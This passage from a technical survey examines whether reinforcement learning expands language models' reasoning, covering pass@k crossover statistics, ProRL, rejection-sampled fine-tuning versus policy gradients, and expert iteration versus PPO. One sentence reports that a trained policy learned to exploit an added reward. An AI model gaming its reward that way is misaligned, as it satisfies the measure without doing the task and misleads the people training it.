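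This evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the base model's abilities limit those of the RL model. Part of their case is that the base model assigns a high average probability per token to the RL model's answers on two AIME problems. However, this average is a poor guide to the probability of the whole answer. At an average probability of 90% per token, a particular answer of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-46}$, and the average would hardly change if one crucial token were very unlikely.

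Pass@256 can also fall when a model has made real discoveries, because it is an average over problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the crossing curves to polarisation, in which training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards failure. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 93% to 55%. In a benchmark with many such pairs, if one more problem went from one in a billion to 30%, average pass@100 would still fall, but by slightly less.

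*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* looks for such hidden gains. It trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training problems and tracks, on separate test sets, the problems that the base model failed in all 256 samples. Some of these became solvable early in training, but over time a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

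The explanation is that most updates can barely raise pass@256. A problem with a true success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so training on it can only improve reliability, and the changes to shared parameters may harm performance on other problems. When the experimenters updated the model only on prompts where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. They gave failures a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so these groups still produced a gradient, which pushed the policy away from its wrong answers. This result is the best reply to Yue and colleagues because it separates what RL can do from the net effect of the usual recipe. However, it comes from one training set and models of one size, and some of the problems with 256 failures will have had success rates near 1% all along.

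### When a crossing is real

Showing that the curves cross needs more careful statistics than most of these studies used. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each point cannot establish that one curve starts above another and ends below it. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, takes the difference between the two models on each problem and builds a confidence band that holds for all values of $k$ at once. A crossing counts only if the whole band lies above zero at some smaller $k$ and below zero at some larger one.

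The nine released models, tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, included four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves visibly crossed for all four, but only one of them met the criterion, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. The other losses may still be real, because such tests have little power to detect them. For one of the nine models, with a thousand prompts and 256 samples per prompt, Chen Yang estimates that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a real loss of the size observed.

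The token limit alone could change the result. DeepScaleR, an RL-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of its base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, so a tight limit understates what the base model can do.

For a cleaner comparison, Chen Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters started ahead of their base models but ended about 2 points behind at $k=128$. The results did not support a loss for either of two models with 7 billion parameters, and one was still slightly ahead. In a separate experiment with up to 4,096 samples on each of 3,000 problems, four GRPO runs from the same small base model all fell behind it near $k=200$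 and stayed behind. Coverage therefore shrinks in some training runs, but not in every model, and by less than the early plots suggested.

The losses are also uneven. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. On average, training improved performance on the hard problems, and the deficit at large $k$ came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model had solved. On each of these, the policy settled on a single wrong answer. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning.

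Zhou explains how training can make a model lose a correct answer without ever penalising it. A problem that the model rarely solves seldom provides any training signal. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same parameters and make the policy less varied, so the rare correct answer may disappear before training has reinforced it. Zhou attributes this loss to small samples, because an optimiser that could compute the exact average reward would raise the probability of every correct answer. In Zhou's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the loss occurs among the boundary problems, which fits this explanation.

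### Longer training

Soon after the paper by Yue and colleagues, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning), finding that the set of problems a model can solve does grow with enough training. On this view, the earlier RL models had stopped training too soon. *ProRL* started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. According to Shan Yang's list of training recipes, the first version ran for 2,000 steps and the second brought the total to 3,000, compared with 450 in the longest run by Yue and colleagues. The second version used 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It also penalised the policy for drifting from a reference model, and periodically reset that reference so that the policy could keep changing.

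Later tests only partly support the claim. In Chen Yang's clean comparison, ProRL was one of the two small models that fell behind their base models as $k$ grew, going from 11.4 points ahead at $k=1$ to 2.1 points behind at $k=128$. Shan Yang tested the second version of ProRL on physics and mathematics with a different method and found that it reliably solved at most three problems that its base model had got wrong in all eight attempts. Across 16 training recipes, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to how many such problems a model solved (rank correlation 0.13).

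The best remaining defence of ProRL is that these tests covered competition mathematics, where the base model had already learned a great deal and there was little left to discover. Neither study tested the logic puzzles in ProRL's training data, where the base model may have had more to learn. A net loss at $k=128$ also does not rule out gains on particular problems, for the reason given above.

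### Finishing, reliability and reach

Pass@k curves describe results after hundreds of attempts, but developers usually report a gain in pass@1. Shan Yang examined what that gain consists of in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All were trained from models that already wrote long reasoning before answering, a case that Yue and colleagues had left largely open. Each model and its base answered every problem eight times, under fixed token limits.

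The analysis splits the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from giving an answer before the tokens run out. Reliability is the gain from finished answers being right more often. Reach covers the problems that one model fails completely. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 50% of those right, for a pass@1 of 30%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a pass@1 of 49.5%. Finishing then accounts for $0.30\times0.55=16.5$ points of the gain and reliability for $0.60\times0.05=3$ points.

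For reach, let $U$ be the problems on which the base model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, and $U'$ the corresponding set for the RL model. With $n$ problems in total and $s(q)$ for a model's success rate on problem $q$,

$$\text{reach}=\frac1n\Big(\sum_{q\in U}s_{\text{RL}}(q)-\sum_{q\in U'}s_{\text{base}}(q)\Big).$$

The subtraction is there because all eight samples can easily fail on a problem that a model sometimes solves, and these chance failures affect both models.

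At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change, and the base models closed most of that gap without training when given more tokens. Where the base model already had enough tokens to finish, the gain came mainly from reliability. For 16 such recipes, tested on physics at the token limits used in training, reliability added 3.2 points on average and finishing added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

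Net reach has the same weakness as average pass@256, since discoveries and losses can cancel out. Following up individual problems gives more direct evidence. Shan Yang checked 144 cases in which an RL model had solved a physics problem and its base model had failed all eight times. Given another 56 attempts at 121 of them, the base model solved 87. Of the remaining 34, 22 no longer counted as discoveries when both models generated new answers, 9 differed only in the form of the answer, and 3 were real discoveries. The other 23 cases were read without more sampling, and 2 of those were also real. So only 5 of the 144 apparent discoveries (3.5%) were real, two of them from ProRL's second version.

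Shan Yang also examined the answers themselves, using language models for most of the reading. For 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the RL model solved more often, a reader picked out the step that made the difference. The base model had written all 26 such steps in some sample, and in 17 cases it had done so in a wrong answer, without carrying the step through. This fits the example of 20 steps whose reliability rises from 35% to 94%, where the policy could already produce the steps and comes to use them more consistently.

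Some choices behind these figures make discoveries harder to find. The main physics set contains only problems that a similar model could sometimes solve. If the base model never got a problem right but left some of its answers unfinished, any gain on that problem counts as an improvement in finishing or reliability, not as a discovery. Such problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the total gain, and counting them as unsolved would raise the net reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points. A harder, unfiltered physics set gave more encouraging results for two models whose training prompts had included hints or parts of solutions. Of their 19 repeated successes on problems that the base model had failed, 13 held up when the solutions were read.

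### Supplying the missing knowledge

If RL cannot find a missing idea, perhaps it can teach the model one that someone provides. Shan Yang tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with 160 hard physics training problems, of which the model solved at most 16 at least once in eight attempts. It seemed to lack the setup, meaning the choice of physical principles and relevant quantities that comes before any algebra.

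Shan Yang tried five ways of supplying the setup: giving a hint in the prompt, providing a teacher's worked derivation, having the model write the setup out, fine-tuning it to begin with questions about the setup, and adding the extra reward that the policy learned to exploit. All five changed what the model did during training. With the hint, for example, the share of required setup claims in its answers rose from 55% to 92%. But on new problems without such help, none of the four versions that could be evaluated did measurably better than plain RL. Plain RL raised the score from 16% to 26%, mostly by getting the model to finish.

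Training repeatedly on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but left the rate on 293 other hard problems unchanged. The experiment shows that a model can follow a supplied idea throughout training without learning to produce that idea when it isn't supplied. It can't show that RL is unable to teach a model new knowledge, because it was very small, with at most 60 updates and one random seed for each kind of help.

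### Agents that search for information

The argument that RL only redistributes existing abilities is based mostly on problems that a model answers in a single response. An agent can use tools, and what it learns from one action can determine the next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to this setting. Pass@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may take up to $T$ rounds of interaction. For instance, to name the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to find out who directed the film before it can search for that person's nationality, so more attempts with one search each can't replace the second search.

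The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions about encyclopedia passages, then tested it on three kinds of problems, 100 of each. Every model had 64 attempts per problem and up to five rounds of search.

| Test problems | Base model solved | RL model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
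| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the two models performed about equally at small $k$, but the RL model's lead grew with $k$, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training questions reduced the number solved to 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude from this that the agent's own exploration expanded what it could do.

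The numbers are small for that conclusion. The RL training left out mathematics, yet that row has three gains and three losses, which suggests how much change chance alone can produce. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so there is probably some real effect. It is less clear whether the effect is a discovery. Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve at any sampling budget, and 64 attempts cannot establish that. They found that RL shifted the agent towards search strategies it already had and improved how it used the results.

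### Where the change happens within an answer

Several experiments locate the change by combining the outputs of the base and RL-trained models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO, which had raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model wrote the answers, but a program inserted the RL model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of RL's gain.

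A good part of the gain came from one word, "Alright", which the RL model habitually used to open. Forcing the base model to start the same way raised pass@1 to 13.2%, and the later substitutions added another 5.2 points. Substituting the base model's own top choice at those positions helped much less, so the benefit came from what the RL model chose and not merely from choosing less randomly.

The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so a change of 4% means roughly 250 substitutions per answer. Each of those tokens may be one that the base model would sometimes have picked, but it would almost never produce the whole series by itself. The mixture also kept more variety than the RL model. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model, though it had to run both models at every token. Much of RL's gain in accuracy therefore does not require the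 loss of coverage that came with it.

The early part of an answer is also where alternatives disappear. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li measured the share that a model found in 320 attempts. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, this share fell from 34% at step 50 to 11% at step 275, while pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%.

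To test whether the model had forgotten the missing solutions, Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation, as in "4 ×". For openings that the trained model rarely chose, this raised its rate of finding a solution that began that way from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help, the model at step 50 reached 11.3%. Training had made the model better at completing these solutions but very unlikely to start them unaided.

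Even the narrowed policy solved more problems than the untrained base model. Pass@256 was 23% for the base model, 60% at step 50 and 39% at step 275. But fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format, so much of the early rise in pass@256 probably came from learning to write answers that the checker accepts. That would count as new behaviour by the budget definition, though few people would call it new reasoning.

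### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k measures whether any of $k$ samples passed, regardless of how. In mathematics, a large $k$ gives a model many chances to reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a base model with more varied errors may benefit from this more than an RL model that repeats one wrong answer. Lucky passes are less likely with test suites and proof checkers. Pass@k also doesn't detect a new method for a problem that the model could already solve. In Countdown, for example, pass@k does not change if a model replaces its only solution with one it has never produced before, although that would be a discovery.

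The usual values of $k$ also cover a narrow range. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with 256 samples will most likely show no successes before or after training, and so miss the hundredfold gain. Such gains matter for later training because they make a first success more likely, and methods such as expert iteration and boundary-aware curricula depend on accumulating them. At the other end of the range, one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that its RL-trained version got right. With ordinary sampling, the base model solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

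Most of this evidence comes from open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family and some already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Results from the few larger models suggest that the effect of RL may change with size. Shan Yang found that four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more net reach than any smaller model. But most of the net reach of the largest, with 32 billion, disappeared under a more lenient check of the answer's format. Running the same comparison on a leading laboratory's model would require the checkpoint from just before RL, which outside researchers rarely have.

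## What rejection-sampled fine-tuning and policy-gradient RL do to the same answers

The coverage losses described above came from models trained with policy gradients. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning also trains a model on its own verified answers, and its first update is, on average, the same as the policy-gradient update, even though it only imitates correct answers and never penalises wrong ones. After that, the effect on rare correct answers depends mostly on how long developers train on one batch before sampling another, and on how they handle duplicate answers.

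### The loop and its variants

One round of rejection-sampled fine-tuning goes as follows:

1. Sample one or more answers to each problem from the current model.
2. Run the verifier and discard every answer that fails.
3. Optionally, thin out the rest by removing duplicates or limiting the number of answers per problem.
4. Fine-tune a model on the remaining pairs of problem $x$ and answer $y$, maximising the sum of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

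The next round samples from the newly trained model. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) took a single answer per problem, always choosing the most likely token. When that answer was wrong, it put the correct one into the prompt as a hint and asked the model again. If the new reasoning reached the correct answer, it trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 answers per question and added the distinct correct ones to the human-written solutions. ReST-EM, from *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), repeats the loop for a few large rounds. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) can alternate between sampling and training much more often, as it does in the experiments in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and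 colleagues, 2025).

| Variant | Attempts per problem | Correct answers kept | Model trained in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | all | the original model |
| Yuan and colleagues | 100 | one per distinct list of equations | the original model, for one round |
| ReST-EM | 32 (mathematics) or 64 (programming) | at most 10 | the original model |
| RAFT (Xiong and colleagues) | 4 | all | the current model |

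### The loop as expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here we observe the problem and the fact that the answer should be correct, while the reasoning that leads there is hidden. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that one rollout is correct. For any distribution $q$ over correct answers,

$$\log p_\theta(x)\ \ge\ -D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

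and the two sides are equal when $q(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)/p_\theta(x)$, which is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers.

The expectation step sets $q$ to this restricted distribution. The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and raises the right-hand side by changing $\theta$ to increase the average log-probability of answers drawn from $q$. Because $\log p_\theta$ can't be lower than the right-hand side, it ends the round at least as high as it began. Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM this way. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains that discarding failures is part of a standard way to sample from $q$, which accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. STaR takes the single most likely answer, which is not a sample from $q$.

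The guarantee assumes that there are enough samples to represent $q$ and that fine-tuning raises the objective, and it covers only the training problems. In Singh and colleagues' programming experiments, accuracy on the 2,342 training problems kept rising, but test accuracy fell in the second round. The guarantee also concerns only the total probability of success, so a model can satisfy it whether it concentrates on one correct answer or keeps several.

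### One step of each method

Suppose we draw $N$ answers to a prompt from the current policy and take one fine-tuning step on the correct ones, dividing the sum by $N$. The expected step is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(x),$$

which is exactly the policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. The failures drop out of the sum because their reward is 0, just as they drop out of the fine-tuning data.

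With many prompts, however, the weighting matters. If the trainer pools all correct answers, a prompt with twelve successes contributes twelve terms and a prompt with one success contributes one. If it averages within each prompt first, both count equally. The sum for a prompt is then divided by its number of successes $K$, not by $N$, and with enough samples this estimates

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x).$$

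A problem solved 1% of the time thus gets a hundred times the weight it has in the ordinary policy gradient. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO roughly follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_\theta}$ when it divides by the standard deviation. This weights each problem by $1/\sqrt{p_\theta(1-p_\theta)}$, which is between the other two weights for problems solved less than half the time and larger than both for those solved more often.

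A prompt gets the full weight of $1/p$ only with unlimited sampling, because it contributes nothing when all its samples fail. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with $N$ samples the expected weight is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, which never exceeds $N$.

| Success rate | Pooled answers | GRPO | Equal prompts, unlimited samples | Equal prompts, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 | 14.9 |
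| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

ReST-EM uses at most ten answers per problem, which serves a similar purpose to equal weighting. With this limit, a problem solved in 30 of 32 attempts counts ten times as much as one solved once, instead of thirty times. One could also move samples from easy prompts to hard ones, as Yao and colleagues do. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this to even out the shortfall from finite sampling.

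Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these weightings to the plain success rate. A flexible enough model reaches the same optimum with all of them, and for a single prompt their gradients all point in the same direction. Equal weighting can therefore help with a neglected problem, but not with a rare solution to a problem that also has a common one.

A constant baseline does not change the expected gradient when the samples come from the current policy. GRPO's group average is not quite constant, because it includes the rollout's own reward, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, or 15/16 for a group of sixteen. Penalising failures therefore adds no information to the expected gradient, although it does change the update from a particular finite batch and matters a great deal once the data come from an older policy.

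### A common solution and a rare one

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A and B are correct and have probabilities of 9% and 1%. C is wrong and has a probability of 90%. If we sample a very large number of answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to fit them exactly, the new probabilities are 90% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. The ratio of A to B stays at nine to one.

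For the policy gradient, suppose that each answer $j$ has its own adjustable score $\theta_j$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_j}$ (a tabular softmax). The gradient for each score is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta_j}=\pi_j\,(r_j-p),$$

which with $p=0.1$ gives +0.081 for A, +0.009 for B and −0.090 for C. A and B earn the same reward, but A's score rises nine times as fast because the policy produces A nine times as often. The gap between them then widens. With very small steps, $e^{-\theta_A}-e^{-\theta_B}$ and the sum of the three scores both stay constant, and from these we can calculate the whole path:

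| Success rate | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| 50% | 48.1% | 1.9% | 25 |
| 90% | 88.8% | 1.2% | 73 |
| 99% | 98.6% | 0.4% | 238 |

B's probability rises at first, because C is losing probability, and later falls below its starting value even though every sample of B receives full reward.

The first fine-tuning step on the kept answers changes the three scores in the same proportions as a policy-gradient step. Fine-tuning then keeps training on the same answers, 10% of which are B, so B's probability rises until it reaches 10%. Policy-gradient RL samples new answers after every step. By the time the success rate is 50%, B makes up only 4% of the correct answers in a new batch, so training on that batch favours A further. A version of RAFT that took one small step per batch would lose B in the same way.

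Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove a similar result for a simple model of multi-step reasoning. Given enough training with exact gradients, REINFORCE (the plain policy gradient), RAFT, GRPO and the related PPO all drive the probability of rare correct paths towards zero. Ordinary fine-tuning does not differentiate through the sampling step, as their RAFT objective does, so the RAFT result applies to it less directly.

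The objective itself does not require this loss. Once C is gone, every split of probability between A and B earns the same reward if there is no penalty for drift. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that with a KL penalty towards the base model, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which would keep A and B at nine to one. A real network may also differ from the table, because A and B share parameters and often steps, so training on A can make B more likely.

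### When B is in the batch, and when it is not

These calculations use exact averages, but training uses a small batch of samples. B appears at least once in 7.7% of batches of 8 samples and in about 62% of batches of 96. If it doesn't appear, neither method can reinforce it, and its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other answers. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the policy gradient removes this limit, and it applies equally to fine-tuning on the kept answers.

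Once B appears, the methods can treat it very differently. Without deduplication, each copy of B is reinforced about as strongly as each copy of A, and A usually has more copies. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of each, so a model that fits the data exactly would give each answer 50%. With 96 samples, B's share after such a fit would be about 31% on average, compared with 10% if we kept every copy. With 8 samples, deduplication can rarely help, because A and B appear together in fewer than 4% of batches.

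In Yuan and colleagues' data, many correct answers repeated the same equations. From 100 samples per question, LLaMA-7B produced 53 correct answers on average but only about five distinct lists of equations. The larger LLaMA-33B produced 89 correct answers and fewer than three distinct lists. Training on the deduplicated data took much less time than training on all of it and gave better results for three of four models, though the differences were small. Some of the remaining variety was superficial, since the deduplication treats 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different.

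Deduplication also amplifies rare mistakes that the verifier misses. If one of 53 accepted answers reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, it makes up about 2% of the original data but 20% of a deduplicated set of five answers. Yuan and colleagues reduced this risk by using a program to check the arithmetic in addition to checking the final result. The problem hardly arises when a proof checker verifies the answers.

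Repeated rounds can also eliminate B, even when every answer is correct. Suppose the policy now produces A 90% of the time and B 10%. A batch of 8 contains no B 43% of the time, and fitting such a batch exactly removes B permanently. If the trainer keeps all copies and repeats this for many rounds, only one answer survives, with a 90% chance that it is A. GRPO makes no update on a batch in which every answer is correct, so it would leave B at 10%. This may be part of why Xiong and colleagues found that training only on successes reduced variety faster than GRPO did.

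### Old data, clipping and restarts

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several updates on one batch. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that produced the data. Policy-gradient trainers therefore multiply each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, a correction called importance sampling. Clipping then stops a rewarded token from contributing once this ratio passes a limit, often 1.2.

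That limit allows rare tokens a much smaller absolute increase. In one batch, clipping lets a token at 60% rise to 72%, but a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. If B depended on a single token with a probability of 1%, that token would need about 22 batches to reach 50%, even if every batch contained it. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit and can make B common in one round, at the risk of overfitting to a single example. The two methods can overlap, though. Xiong and colleagues also test a version of RAFT with importance sampling and clipping.

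Training on old data also changes the effect of the baseline. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved the answers from a 1,000-step RL run, then repeated the same RL updates on them from the same base model. After an initial improvement, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell to almost zero by step 100. Small numerical differences had made the new policy drift from the one that generated the answers. Once the two policies differ, the baseline term no longer averages to zero and pushes them further apart.

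They then tried plain fine-tuning on all the saved answers, both right and wrong, without using the rewards. With one update per batch, in the original order, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original run's on average across four benchmarks. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, repeated training on just the last batch recovered nearly all of the final performance, though a smaller model needed the last 50 batches. Imitation can therefore use very little data to transfer what RL has found, which suggests that most of the computation goes into finding better answers. The comparison covers at most 32 attempts per problem, so it can't show whether imitation also transfers solutions as rare as B.

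Many versions of rejection-sampled fine-tuning also restart from the base model in every round, which limits the damage that earlier rounds can do to other abilities. When Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the latest model, both did about equally well on the programming tasks used in training, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Repeated rounds of sampling still helped on MATH, where a second and a third round reached 41.0% and 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%.

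Restarting can lose rare successes. If the first round finds B and the third does not, a restarted model trained only on the third round's data never learns from B. Pooling the data from all rounds avoids this, provided that thousands of newer answers don't dilute the few old successes too much.

### Search in place of plain sampling

The fine-tuning step can use correct answers from any source. STaR takes advantage of this by giving the model hints on problems it has failed, but Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Yuan and colleagues instead pooled answers from several models, which raised the number of distinct solutions per question from about 5 to 13.

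A search guided by a model's own probabilities can find new answers. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A tree search ran 10,000 simulated games for every move, returning most often to the moves that had worked well. A neural network learned to imitate the search, and its preferences then guided the next search. The guided search won 97% of games against the original search, while doubling the original's number of simulations won only 56%. By looking ahead from each position, the search could find strong sequences of moves that the network alone would rarely have played.

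In the example with three answers, suppose the model takes B's first step 2% of the time and then succeeds half the time. Plain sampling with 96 attempts yields about one copy of B on average, and often none. A search that identifies five possible first steps, including B's, and tries each 19 times yields nine or ten copies on average, and misses B about twice in a million searches. The kept answers no longer follow the model's own distribution restricted to successes, so the nine-to-one ratio from the EM calculation doesn't hold.

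A policy gradient can't simply use these extra copies. The search produces B in about 10% of its attempts and the model in 1%, so importance sampling would multiply each copy's contribution by a tenth. The extra copies would make the estimate less noisy, but on average B would get no more reinforcement than it would from the model's own samples. Fine-tuning without this correction keeps all the extra weight that the search gives B.

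Search helps only if the program can list the useful first step and has enough compute to explore what follows. In Hex, the rules supply every legal move, and simulated games show which positions are promising. Ordinary written reasoning has no such list, and it is hard to tell from half a solution whether it will succeed, so much of what researchers call expert iteration with language models, including ReST-EM, still collects its data by plain sampling. Formal proof is closer to Hex because Lean can check each tactic and return the remaining goals.

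## Experiments comparing rejection-sampled fine-tuning with RL

Few experiments have tested what the example with three answers predicts about each method's effect on a rare correct answer. Most experiments instead train the same model both ways and compare average accuracy, and their results disagree. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning matches or beats RL in some, but ends more than ten points behind in others. A fair test gives both methods the same starting model, problems, verifier and number of sampled answers, and takes the fine-tuning answers from the model being trained. Few of the comparisons below meet all of these conditions, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

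### Expert iteration and PPO on school word problems

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school word problems. PPO is a policy-gradient method that clips its updates and takes its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward. The experiments used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, an older open model from Meta.

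Each round of expert iteration sampled 96 answers to every training question, removed wrong answers and duplicates, pooled the rest with those from earlier rounds, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set. The rounds ended when validation accuracy stopped rising. PPO sampled four answers per question and updated the current model. Some runs began with a model already trained on human-written solutions, while others had only two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows GSM8K results for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, in that order.

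| Start and training | Solved with one answer | Solved within 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41%, 48% | 72%, 84% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration | 48%, 53% | 80%, 88% |
| Human solutions, then PPO | 44%, 51% | 77%, 85% |
| Two examples in the prompt | 5%, 3% | 22%, 27% |
| Two examples, then expert iteration | 31%, 40% | 45%, 83% |
| Two examples, then PPO | 32%, 41% | 50%, 83% |

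On SVAMP without human solutions, expert iteration scored well above PPO when allowed one answer per problem (58% and 69%, against 44% and 51%), but their scores were close when allowed 96 attempts.

Expert iteration's lead over PPO after fine-tuning on human solutions is partly due to the two methods training different models. Expert iteration used the fine-tuned model only to generate answers, then trained the original model on them. PPO continued training the fine-tuned model, whose answers had become less varied after four passes through the human solutions. When Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model for only two passes before PPO, it solved 80% of problems within 96 attempts, the same as expert iteration.

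Expert iteration also used about ten times as many rollouts as PPO, which needed around 60,000 when it started from a model fine-tuned on human solutions. In the runs without human solutions, sampling four answers per question instead of 96 reduced expert iteration's total to PPO's level and lowered accuracy by only a few points.

### Did either method explore?

Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method explored far beyond what the model already knew from pretraining or fine-tuning. Both converged quickly, and more detailed rewards did not help. Given 96 attempts at each problem, most of the models first fine-tuned on human solutions solved nearly the same share of problems. The smaller model solved 76% after two passes through the human solutions and no RL, only four points less than after expert iteration.

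The runs without human solutions fit this conclusion less well. In these runs, training raised the share of test problems that the larger model solved within 96 attempts from 27% to 83%. By the budget definition, more than half of the test problems look like discoveries at that budget, but many of them probably don't involve new reasoning. Before training, the larger model did worse than the smaller one with a single answer (3% against 5%). Weaker arithmetic can't easily explain this, which suggests that the larger model was failing to write answers in the expected form.

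A better test is whether a model's own successes can replace human solutions. The larger model's could, since it reached 83% without human solutions and 84% with them. The smaller model reached 45–50% without them and 72–76% with them. Human solutions therefore put about a quarter of the problems within the smaller model's reach, which neither expert iteration nor PPO had done. This supports the conclusion about weak exploration, at least for the smaller model.

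The training settings also limited exploration. Without human solutions, PPO often collapsed at high sampling temperatures, so the researchers used a temperature of 0.2, which produces little variety in the answers. They also tried starting rollouts partway through a human solution and moving the starting point back, as Salimans and Chen had done in Montezuma's Revenge. This did no better than ordinary PPO. But the model in that test already solved about 40% of GSM8K problems on the first try, so a method for reaching rare rewards could not help much.

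### Small models trained from scratch

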